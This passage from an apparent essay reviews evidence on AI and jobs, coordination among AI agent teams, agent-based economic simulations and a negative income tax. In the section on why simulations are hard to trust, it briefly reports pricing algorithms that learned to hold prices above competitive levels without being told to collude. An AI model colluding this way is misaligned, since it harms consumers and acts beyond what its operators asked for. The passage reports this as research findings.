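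Firms have mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers' employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people use AI more to help with their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguish codified knowledge, which can be taught from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Employment fell for young workers in jobs that depend on codified knowledge and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. That makes sense if AI is best at what people have already written down.

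They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates are still in the same direction but depend more on how they set up the calculation.

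Other American studies have mixed results. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposed sectors gained employment up to 2024, and Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release but also signs that part of the trend began earlier. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found declines in junior employment like those in the ADP data, according to an indicators update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. A fall in junior jobs could even explain that increase, since average pay in an occupation rises when it employs fewer beginners.

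### Studies that ask who uses AI

A measure of exposure shows what AI could do in a job, but not whether the firms that cut back on hiring were using it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have better data on this. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared since chatbots arrived.

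They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who use chatbots every day. Work itself did change, though. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, a change the DeepMind model does not allow for.

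Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms simply buy AI and stop hiring beginners. AI could still have contributed, because a firm that hasn't adopted it might hire fewer juniors if its customers now use AI themselves or if it expects to need fewer people soon. The Danish records also end before AI agents came into wide use.

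For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of firms used AI, yet more than 90% of executives reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise it by 0.5%.

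At the level of the whole American workforce, the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed, between ChatGPT's release and March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study compares different things:

| Study | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
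| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | Other reasons why the two groups diverged |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters | Harm that reaches both alike, and anything after 2024 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Each firm with its executive's guess at how it would have done without AI | Firms that don't exist yet, and sales lost to rivals that use AI |
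| Yale Budget Lab | The American workforce before and after ChatGPT | Large changes in a small group |

The last of these gaps is important. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6%. A hiring boom elsewhere could easily hide that.

The survey of executives might give little warning of the sudden job losses that can occur in the DeepMind model. In that scenario, AI-only firms undercut firms that employ people, so managers of existing firms could truthfully report that AI had not changed their staffing until shortly before those rivals took their customers.

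### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it also estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

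Layoffs attributed to AI have accelerated. The outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas had linked more than 180,000 job losses to AI by July 2026, 112,000 of them that year, according to The Irish Times (2026). The share of American layoff announcements attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, Forkast reported.

These figures rely on the reasons companies give, and companies have motives for giving one reason over another. Martha Gimbel, head of the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that some firms engage in "AI washing" by blaming AI for cuts caused by weak revenue and shrinking margins. By contrast, when Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs, its head of personnel told staff that AI was not replacing the roles. Layoff counts also leave out people firms never hired. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, personnel executives say AI's effects are clearer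 in merged roles and avoided hiring. SIEPR suggests that AI may partly explain why unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026.

In June, Imas told Patel that he had seen no evidence of a white-collar jobs apocalypse. He was more worried that investors might come to think a firm without layoffs was failing to adapt to AI. Firms might then cut jobs just to look modern, and others would copy them. *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI 'Cascade Effect' on Jobs* (2026) reports that Imas called this a "cascade effect" and said a firm might be worse off after the layoffs than before. A cascade would add unnecessary cuts, unlike AI washing, in which firms attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway. The group's own model cannot produce a cascade because its firms replace people only when doing so saves money.

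Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has been much more alarmed. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By May 2026 he had softened his view somewhat and was describing automation as a multiplier of output, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment of 4.0% is far below the range he gave, but the five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

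Imas denied mass job loss, but his answer does not rule out harm to junior workers. *Organizing Intelligence*, which he published four months later, acknowledges that junior employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, depending on the study, and that starting wages have dropped by 4.2%.

### Start-ups and freelancers

New firms should show the effects of AI on organisation early. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, they used samples of nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed firms.

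The AI-native firms employed 25% fewer people. The share of engineers on their staff was 13% higher, and the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native firms had a higher valuation per employee. But valuations reflect investors' expectations of future profit, and enthusiasm for AI could raise them before a firm produces anything more. Separate research described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* also finds that generative AI has weakened the link between a start-up's growth and its hiring.

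Freelance platforms have seen sharper changes. A study by Teutloff and co-authors, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%. Other studies found fewer jobs and lower earnings, with the remaining listings shifting towards more complex work. Clients can stop commissioning a freelancer at once, without ending a contract or reorganising a team, so researchers can detect AI's effects early on these platforms, but the pace there is a poor guide to how fast the same changes would happen inside companies.

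### How well do AI agents work together?

The DeepMind model depends on how output grows as a firm adds copies of an AI. Imas and his co-authors take their main estimate from *Swarm scaling*, a September 2026 post by the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that output grows roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would produce between 3.0 and 4.8 times as much. The power would have to exceed one for AI to cross the model's threshold for giant firms.

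In the model's main formula, this power equals the coordination score for large teams. An AI that scored 0.48 would work best in firms of between two and three copies, and one that scored 0.68 in firms of between four and five. Both scores are below the 0.75 assigned to human coders in the example. But Imas and his co-authors made up the human scores to illustrate the theory, so the comparison doesn't show that people coordinate better than AI. Showing that would require data from human teams of different sizes working on the same tasks.

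AI companies already use far larger groups. According to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a group can still be worthwhile despite low output per agent if the answer is valuable enough or needed quickly. Imas and colleagues concede in a footnote that Ord's estimate leaves out the value of speed and so probably understates the value of AI teams.

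*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It comes from a different team than the start-up study, based at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT. The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Groups of agents did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depended on the one before. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%.

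How the agents were organized mattered as much as how many there were. Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and unchecked, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. Imas and his co-authors cite the 17.2 figure and the losses on planning as evidence that AI coordinates badly. The 17.2 figure is weak evidence for this because the agents behind it were not trying to coordinate.

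These experiments also don't quite match the DeepMind model. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member of a larger team had less to work with. In the model, eight copies cost eight times as much as one, and the firm wants to know whether they produce more than eight times the output.

The models they tested are old by late-2026 standards, and newer work suggests that training can improve coordination. Zarov and his co-authors trained one model to run a small organisation made up of its own copies, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. The organisation beat a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but coding did not improve. Nemotron 3 Super, which was built on the same base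 model but did not have this training, did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when placed in the same kind of organisation.

Most of that gain came from extra computing. When a single copy could think for longer and write as much text as the whole team, it achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The team's larger advantage was speed: it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. A customer who needs an answer by the evening might pay a lot for that speed, but the DeepMind model leaves out time and so doesn't count this benefit.

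Two other recent studies are harder to interpret. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams of about eight agents use the fewest tokens (the units of text a model processes) per agent when building web applications. This looks like the firms of seven copies in the DeepMind example, but the best size in that example depends on output, not token use. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, in groups of 1, 4 and 16, to estimate how success on two benchmarks rises with the number of agents. Success rates are an awkward measure of this because they stop at 100%. If one agent solves half the problems, sixteen can at most double the score, so the score can grow at most as the number of agents to the power 0.25, however well they cooperate.

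### Which findings favour the DeepMind model?

Imas and his co-authors argue that AI has changed the economy so little because it still coordinates badly. Every estimate they cite is well below the threshold, which supports the premise. But several other explanations would also account for the small effect. Humlum and Vestergaard think firms are still reorganising, as they did in the early years of computers. Executives who answered the survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so firms may not be using it much yet. Charles Jones would point to the weak links that machines have not taken over.

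Single agents may also matter more than teams. Imas and colleagues themselves report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. If the economy follows the same pattern, agents that can finish a month's work alone might transform it before anyone solves the coordination problem.

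The findings on pay and jobs fit the group's expectations less well. Imas predicted that AI would affect wages before employment, but in the ADP data the adjustment has so far come mainly through employment, with little sign of it in base pay. The fall in starting wages supports his prediction, and the model can produce job losses first if young people have good alternatives to the work on offer. But because the model can produce either order, the observed order isn't much of a test of it.

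Imas and his co-authors see the small size of AI-native start-ups as support for the model, in which firms can shrink while AI is skilled but coordinates poorly. But the model includes AI copies in a firm's size, and Kim and Koning counted only people. By the model's measure, a start-up with fifteen employees and thirty agents is larger than one with twenty employees and no agents. Without a count of the agents, the finding shows only that these firms operate with fewer people, which almost any theory of automation would predict. Kim and Koning's own explanation is that start-ups build AI into the product they sell, where it does work that would otherwise require a larger staff.

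The contrast between junior and senior workers is more promising. In the model, experienced people keep their value because they are good at coordinating others, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise tacit knowledge. Studying experts who work mostly alone could help separate the two explanations. If their pay and employment hold up as well as those of managers, tacit knowledge is the better explanation. The lower share of managers in AI-native firms is weak evidence against the coordination explanation, although smaller firms also have less need for managers.

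The results for freelancers fit the DeepMind model because most freelancers work alone and gain nothing from a team's mix of skills. They fit the older task model equally well, since AI can write and translate. Jackson and Kanik's account of partial replacement also fits, as it predicts both the fall in demand for writers and the rise in demand for machine-learning programmers. To support the DeepMind model over its rivals, economists would need to see firms change size when AI got better at coordinating but no better at individual tasks, and no study has yet isolated such a case.

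### What the group wants measured

Imas and colleagues end their paper by asking for benchmarks that measure how output grows with the number of identical copies of an AI when each has the same amount of compute, alongside the usual tests of individual skill. Repeating them for each new generation of models would show whether AI is approaching the threshold. The tests would need large groups of agents, because ordinary benchmark noise could hide the difference in small ones. With ten agents, an AI just below the threshold, at 0.98, would produce about 9.5 times as much as a single copy, and one just above it, at 1.02, about 10.5 times as much. With a thousand agents, the figures would be about 870 and 1,150.

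They also want company records that cover the AI a firm rents as well as its employees, and that compare spending on the two over time. Economists could then tell whether start-ups with few employees are really small. Tracking the whole range of firms in each industry would show whether AI-only companies were replacing those that employ people, which is the warning sign for sudden job losses.

Last, they ask for data that follow the same workers and employers over several years and include workers' skills. Economists could then see which people move into AI-heavy firms, and separate the direct effect of better AI on a worker's pay from the effect of the employer's reorganisation. Denmark's official registers already link workers to employers month by month. Economists would also need to know how much each firm spends on AI, which usually only the firm and its suppliers know.

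## Can simulations show how a post-AGI economy would work?

Economists can learn only so much about a post-AGI economy from better data on today's firms. They can also solve equations, as Imas and colleagues do, or simulate a small economy on a computer, as Google DeepMind asked for in its advert.

### How an agent-based model works

A modeller starts by creating the agents, perhaps a thousand households, fifty firms and a government, and gives them savings, skills and other traits. In traditional models, agents make decisions by fixed rules, such as "spend 80% of income" or "raise prices after selling out". In newer models, they learn by trial and error or use a language model to decide. The modeller then sets up markets that match buyers with sellers and workers with employers.

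The economy then runs in rounds. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), a study of how opinions spread, uses a simple version in which language models play the households and fixed rules govern a single firm and a government. Households act one at a time, choosing from a few categories that the program turns into numbers. The firm updates production, prices and wages, the government collects taxes and pays subsidies, and the next household faces a slightly different economy. To test a policy in such a model, researchers run the economy many times with the policy and many times without it, so that they don't mistake a chance result for an effect.

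In an equilibrium model, the modeller looks for a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, rather than simulating the economy round by round. In Imas and colleagues' model, this means that every active firm breaks even, no new firm could enter at a profit, and supply equals demand. This approach lets them prove results for every economy that meets their assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the cases that somebody runs. But the equations don't describe how the economy reaches that state.

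The path matters in the cascade of layoffs that worries Imas. If the first of 100 firms will cut staff whatever the others do, the second will do so once one other firm has, the third once two others have, and so on, then all 100 eventually cut staff. But if the second firm waits for two others, only the first firm cuts staff. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not. A model that used the firms' average willingness to copy each other would miss the difference. But nobody could measure each real firm's willingness this precisely, so a simulated cascade would be weak evidence that a real one was coming.

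Some simulations don't model households or firms that react to one another. RAND, the American research organisation, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly solves the same growth equations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. This method is good for showing how uncertain a forecast is. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average when AI could replace workers completely than when it could only assist them. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with very fast growth probably pulled up the average. RAND calls the result an upper bound because it assumes the AI is safe and firms deploy it successfully.

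### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), by a team based mainly at the software company Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to design policy with learning agents. It simulates an economy in which the workers and the tax-setter all use reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that bring more reward.

Either four or ten workers move around a grid and gather wood and stone. They can trade these materials or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Workers want coins and dislike effort, and each extra coin matters less than the last. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the tax-setter chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. The workers share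 the tax revenue equally.

In the main comparison, the tax-setter's goal was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of everyone's income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. Suppose four workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. Productivity is 100 and equality is 0.67, for a score of 67. If a tax leaves them with 18, 21, 24 and 27, productivity drops to 90 but equality rises to 0.89, and the score is 80. By this measure the tax is an improvement, though someone who cared less about equality might disagree.

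Training the workers and the tax-setter together is unstable, because the workers' best strategy changes whenever the tax-setter changes the rates. Workers who face high taxes and tiring work before they have learned to earn much may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore made work more tiring gradually, then exposed the workers to random taxes, and only later let the tax-setter pursue its goal.

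They compared the learned taxes with no tax at all, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. On equality times productivity, the learned taxes scored 12% higher than Saez's formula with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. On a second goal, average wellbeing with more weight given to the poor, the gain was about 8% with four workers but only about 2% with ten. These results are weak evidence of how the taxes would perform in a country with millions of taxpayers.

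The comparison was reasonably fair to Saez. His formula depends on how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and the team tried many values for that response and kept the one that worked best. In a simpler economy of 100 workers that met the formula's assumptions, the learned taxes matched the formula's almost exactly. But the formula assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's, which is false once workers trade. The 12% gain is therefore mostly evidence that these interactions matter.

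A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, even though they never earned that much. The best builder responded to the tax by buying less wood and stone, and the price of both fell. This interaction would be hard to find with equations. High earners also learned to shift income between tax years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. The researchers had not programmed either response.

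Zheng and colleagues claim that their approach escapes the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people adapt to it. The simulated workers do adapt, but they pursue goals that the researchers chose, so a wrong assumption about what people want would still produce the wrong tax. The researchers themselves say that nobody should apply their conclusions to the real world. Their economy also contains no machines that could replace the workers, so despite its name the AI Economist does not model an economy with AGI. A tax-setter would face a different problem if most income went to the owners of compute.

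### Language models as households and firms

Some later researchers extended the approach with agents that still learn by trial and error, as Mi and co-authors did in *TaxAI* (2023), a simulator and benchmark for such agents. Others replaced the learning with language models, as Li and co-authors did in *EconAgent* (2024). *EconAI* (2026), which cites both papers, gives its agents memories and personalities that change over time.

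Researchers have already used multi-agent simulations to compare real policy options. *Margin Play* (2026) simulates policies for Maranhão, a state in northern Brazil, and finds that one package raises regional welfare by 17.5% over a reference scenario. But the scenario labelled "pessimistic" also scores 0.3% higher than the reference. A single welfare score can obscure how a scenario differs from the reference, so readers would need to look at the score's components before acting on it.

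With a language model, the modeller does not have to write a rule for every situation. The program describes a household's circumstances in words, and the model generates the household's decision. *AgentEconomist* (2026) creates households from the records of a long-running American survey of family incomes, then adds firms, a bank and a government. The user proposes an economic idea, and the system turns it into an experiment with adjustable policy settings. The survey data make the simulated families resemble real ones at the start of a run, but the language model generates their later choices.

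*SimCity* (2025) goes further by giving language models all four main roles: households, firms, the central bank and the government. The simulated economy has many kinds of goods. Its creators checked the results against a list of established macroeconomic patterns, which the simulation reproduced reliably. They then tried new economic scenarios and judged the predictions coherent and informative, but they state that they have not calibrated the simulation to real data and that it does not predict reality. The check against known patterns therefore shows that the simulated economy behaves sensibly in familiar ways, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

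Google DeepMind has built software called Concordia for simulating groups of language-model agents. The survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dizaji that used Concordia and another existing framework, the AI Economist, to compare learning agents with language-based ones under different systems of government. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by seven DeepMind researchers including Tomašev, Franklin and Julian Jacobs, discusses markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The researchers classify these "sandbox economies" by whether people design them deliberately and by how easily their effects spill into the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards a large, unplanned one whose effects spill over very easily. The paper is conceptual and concerns real markets, but a simulation could test some of its ideas, such as using auctions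 to divide resources fairly.

### Why the results are hard to trust

Modellers usually check a simulation against history. If it reproduces past recessions, they have some reason to trust its predictions about the next one. A post-AGI economy has no history to check against, and matching today's economy is only a partial substitute. Survey data can show how families spend their wages, but not how they would live if wages were a small part of their income.

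The results also depend on how agents make decisions. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. One explanation is that the algorithms explored too little, and in some studies forcing them to explore more lowered prices. A simulation could therefore produce a cartel or a competitive market depending on how much its agents explore during training. Neither result can be generalized to real markets without knowing how companies would train their pricing agents.

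A further problem is that language models are trained on economics textbooks and articles. Engel's law, for example, is the finding that households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. A simulated household might follow this pattern because the model captures something about how people live, or because its training data describes Engel's law. Researchers could separate the two by testing simulations on findings published after the model's training ended. Even then, a model trained on economists' beliefs about AGI may repeat them, and its output would look like independent support for those beliefs.

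Simulated people may also be too alike. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work on "diminished diversity-of-thought" in a language model. Shared errors don't cancel out. If a thousand simulated households each misjudge their spending by about £10, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, their average spending will be off by about 30p. If they all use the same model and share its bias, the average will be off by about £10.

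Better models won't necessarily fix this. Hadfield and Koh report that the best model in a 2024 test did only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic situations. Models have improved greatly since, but a simulated household that plans its budget perfectly doesn't behave like a typical one. As AI gets better at economics, it may get worse at imitating people, who make the kinds of mistakes Imas has spent his career studying.

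The objection is weaker when the agents in the simulation represent AI. In a post-AGI economy, software might do much of the buying, selling and negotiating, and a language model is a far more natural stand-in for that software than for a family. *Diagon* (2026) is a testbed for labour markets made up of AI agents, whereas most earlier studies placed language models in roles that economists had designed for people. But today's agents may behave differently from AGI, and in the language-model simulations that *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* surveys, the underlying model stays fixed. The agents can reflect on what has happened but don't acquire lasting new skills, so these simulations omit the improvement in AI that would be transforming the economy.

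### Testing a policy in many possible economies

Defenders of simulation can reply that a model may be useful even if it predicts nothing. *Economic Simulations with AI*, a research project at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is meant to let policymakers "test-drive" decisions in structured what-if scenarios. Suppose researchers try two taxes in 100 simulated economies that differ in how fast AI spreads and how people respond to lower pay. The first tax gives the better result in 70 of them but bankrupts the government in 20. The second usually gives a worse result but never bankrupts the government. A cautious government could reasonably choose the second without knowing which economy it will face.

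This is the best argument for building such models, but it requires a different approach from the AI Economist's. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated runs in the same setting produced similar taxes, while changing the map, the workers' starting positions or the goal typically produced tax schedules almost four times as far apart. They saw this as a sign that their method adapts well, but it also gives a government that doesn't know which setting it is in reason not to adopt the best tax from any one of them.

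If 20 of the 100 simulations in a robustness test end in bankruptcy, that does not mean the chance of bankruptcy is 20%, because the researchers chose which economies to simulate. All 100 may also share a mistaken assumption, such as that people will keep obeying tax laws when few have jobs. Simulations are therefore better for finding a policy's weaknesses than for proving that it is safe.

Some proposals have not yet been tested even in simulation. *Token Taxes* recommends a surcharge each time a customer pays to use an AI model, and calls for agent-based modelling of the surcharge's economic effects. Customers might use less AI, switch to a model they can run themselves, or pass the cost on to their own buyers, and these reactions would affect one another.

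### The group's own choice of method

Imas's group does not appear to have published an agent-based model so far. Imas and colleagues used equilibrium theory for their first formal paper. Jacobs and Imas used several AI agents to evaluate policies, but did not have agents live and trade under them.

An equilibrium model was a sensible place to start. It let the group prove that firms can grow without limit once AI coordinates well enough, whereas a simulation with a few thousand agents could only have suggested this. It also suits Imas's habit of choosing an outcome and working out what would have to be true for it to happen. Other researchers can check the algebra more easily than they can check the reasons a language model generates for quitting a simulated job.

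The group's model is less suited to the path Imas fears. In June he told Patel that one of the worst outcomes might be a slow "drip" of people into lower-paid work. This happened to American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. The technology to replace them already existed, but automation was gradual, and many ended up in jobs that paid less. Imas worries that such a decline never looks like an emergency, so governments don't respond as quickly as they did to Covid. Unlike the group's model, an agent-based one could track workers into worse jobs year by year, and could include voters who notice late and a government that acts only when unemployment jumps.

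## Which policies does the group recommend?

Jacobs and Imas recommend a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the payment as people earn more. Payments start as soon as someone's income falls, so the tax would help people who drift into worse jobs even if governments didn't notice it happening. They would support it with targeted industrial policy (state help for chosen industries) and phase in the measures.

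### Twenty-four measures and four criteria

In their working paper, Jacobs and Imas assess twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures. In the shorter essay, they judge eleven policies under four headings: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility and implementation, and durability across scenarios.

A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. Retraining is easy to introduce because most governments already do some of it, but it has little value in an economy with no jobs to train for. Giving every citizen a block of company shares might work in that economy but would be very hard to get through a parliament today. A monthly payment protects people's welfare but leaves them dependent on whoever controls the budget.

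Agency is the least common of these criteria in economics, where policy papers tend to compare costs with gains in income. Including it adds some of the politics that Imas told Patel his formal models lacked.

### What scores from AI agents can establish

Jacobs and Imas used a kind of multi-agent evaluation. In a typical one, each AI agent takes a role or a criterion, scores a policy with reasons, and responds to the other agents' criticism. A final step then combines the scores. The method is appealing largely because it can assess many combinations. Scoring 24 measures on four criteria in five scenarios would require 480 separate judgements, and a human panel would tire long before finishing. Researchers can also repeat the exercise with different wording to see which rankings stay the same.

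A ranking that passes that test is stable but may still be wrong. As with simulated households, there are no post-AGI outcomes to check the scores against, and the agents may repeat what economists already believe. Economists have written warmly about the negative income tax for sixty years. *A negative income tax for today's America*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes it as "irresistibly appealing to economists". A high score for the policy could just reflect that enthusiasm.

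The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose one policy scores 9 for welfare, 5 for agency, 4 for feasibility and 8 for durability, and another scores 6, 6, 8 and 5. The first has the higher simple average, 6.5 to 6.25, but if feasibility counts double, the second leads by 6.6 to 6.0. How much feasibility should count is a judgement about what matters, so calculation can't settle it. The scores are therefore best used to organise the argument, and the recommendation needs reasons that don't depend on them.

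### Why "least regret"?

Jacobs and Imas describe their strategy as one of "least regret". In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. A cautious planner works out each policy's regret in every scenario and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe job losses | Almost no human work | Largest regret |
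|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Shares for every citizen | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The negative income tax is the best policy in only one column, but it scores close to the best in the others. People can use the rule without agreeing on how likely each scenario is, which suits Imas's distrust of forecasts. Its weakness is that it selects the same policy whether a planner thinks the last column very unlikely or expects it within ten years. If a planner gave that column a probability of one half and split the rest evenly among the others, the shares would score 6.75 on average and the negative income tax 6.0.

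A phased strategy softens this problem, because a government could start with the negative income tax and move to shares later if human work disappeared. But by then, shares in AI companies may be far more expensive, and voters whose work no longer matters to the economy may have less power to demand them. Governments that pursue industrial policy often back the wrong firms and find it hard to stop. The policy could still help with funding if it brought production, and therefore profits, to places where the government can tax them.

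### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax has two settings, the guarantee and the withdrawal rate. As Moffitt (2003) sets it out, the payment is the guarantee minus the withdrawal rate multiplied by the person's own income. With a guarantee of 12,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns 10,000 receives 12,000 − 5,000, or 7,000:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
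| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 24,000 | 0 | 24,000 |

The payment ends when earnings reach the guarantee divided by the rate. A lower rate of 30% would let people keep more of each extra pound, but the payment would then continue up to earnings of 40,000, and many more people would receive it. Milton Friedman proposed the scheme in 1962. He later suggested a guarantee of $3,600 a year for a family of four and a rate of 50%, which would have ended the payment at earnings of $7,200.

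Economists usually object that people would work less. The effect depends on what the scheme replaces. If an older benefit falls by a pound for every pound earned, its recipients gain nothing from a small job, and a 50% rate gives some of them a reason to start work. But someone earning 20,000 who used to get nothing now receives 2,000 and keeps only half of any raise, which makes working fewer hours more attractive.

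The United States ran four experiments with negative income taxes between 1968 and 1980, and Canada ran one. Researchers still disagree about the results. In a re-analysis, Riddell rejects the data from Gary and Seattle because the groups receiving payments and the comparison groups differed at the start. Riddell finds that people in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba cut their work by similar amounts, which were far larger than the accepted estimates. Other recent re-estimates find small or insignificant effects. In Manitoba, Riddell also finds large increases in happiness, marital satisfaction, social activity and work done at home, so some of the lost hours went to things that people valued.

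More recent basic income pilots look more reassuring. Fortune (2026) reports that participants, who usually had low incomes, spent more on basic needs and other people, and kept their jobs. These pilots are only a rough guide. A payment that does not shrink as earnings rise discourages work less than a negative income tax does, and people are unlikely to give up a career for a payment they know will end.

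AGI would weaken the objection in one respect. If a machine can do a job for a quarter of today's wage, a person who stops doing it costs the economy only about a quarter as much as before. But during a long transition, many people would still do work that machines could not, and the objection would apply fully to them.

When several benefits shrink together, workers can keep very little of any extra earnings. A worker who loses 50p of negative income tax, 30p of housing support and 12p in payroll tax for each extra pound earned would keep 8p. The Niskanen Center essay argues for redesigning how America's many aid programmes phase out, and accepts that reform has to start from existing programmes. It also notes that the idea has attracted little political support in Washington, which should count against it under the feasibility criterion.

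The formula must count dividends and rents as well as wages. Otherwise someone with 50,000 a year in dividends and no job would receive the full 12,000. This problem would matter more with AGI than it did in 1962, because more income would come from ownership.

### What happens if wages collapse?

The cost of a negative income tax rises automatically when wages fall, which is its purpose. But taxes on wages bring in less at the same time. Take an invented economy of ten adults who earn nothing, 8,000, 16,000, 24,000, 30,000, 36,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 96,000, under the same scheme:

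| | At first | Wages fall by three-quarters | No wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 360,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Cost of the payments | 24,000 | 75,000 | 120,000 |
| Wages above 24,000 | 168,000 | 0 | 0 |

At first, a tax of about 14% on wages above 24,000 would cover all the payments. After the fall, the payments cost more than three times as much and nobody earns enough to fund them. When all wages are gone, everyone without other income gets the full guarantee. The scheme is then the same as a basic income, except that it excludes people who live well from what they own.

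There may still be money for the payments. If wages were initially 60% of national income, national income was 600,000. If AI doubled it to 1.2 million while wages fell to 90,000, the payments would take about 7% of the income that goes to owners, or 10% if wages disappeared. Without output growth, these figures would be 15% and 20%, and the tax would be much harder to impose.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates that AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP, without extra taxes, once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation. This figure is for the worst case, in which AI creates no new jobs or tasks. A government that took a larger share of AI profits could start sooner. The estimate also assumes that the profits stay where the government can collect its share.

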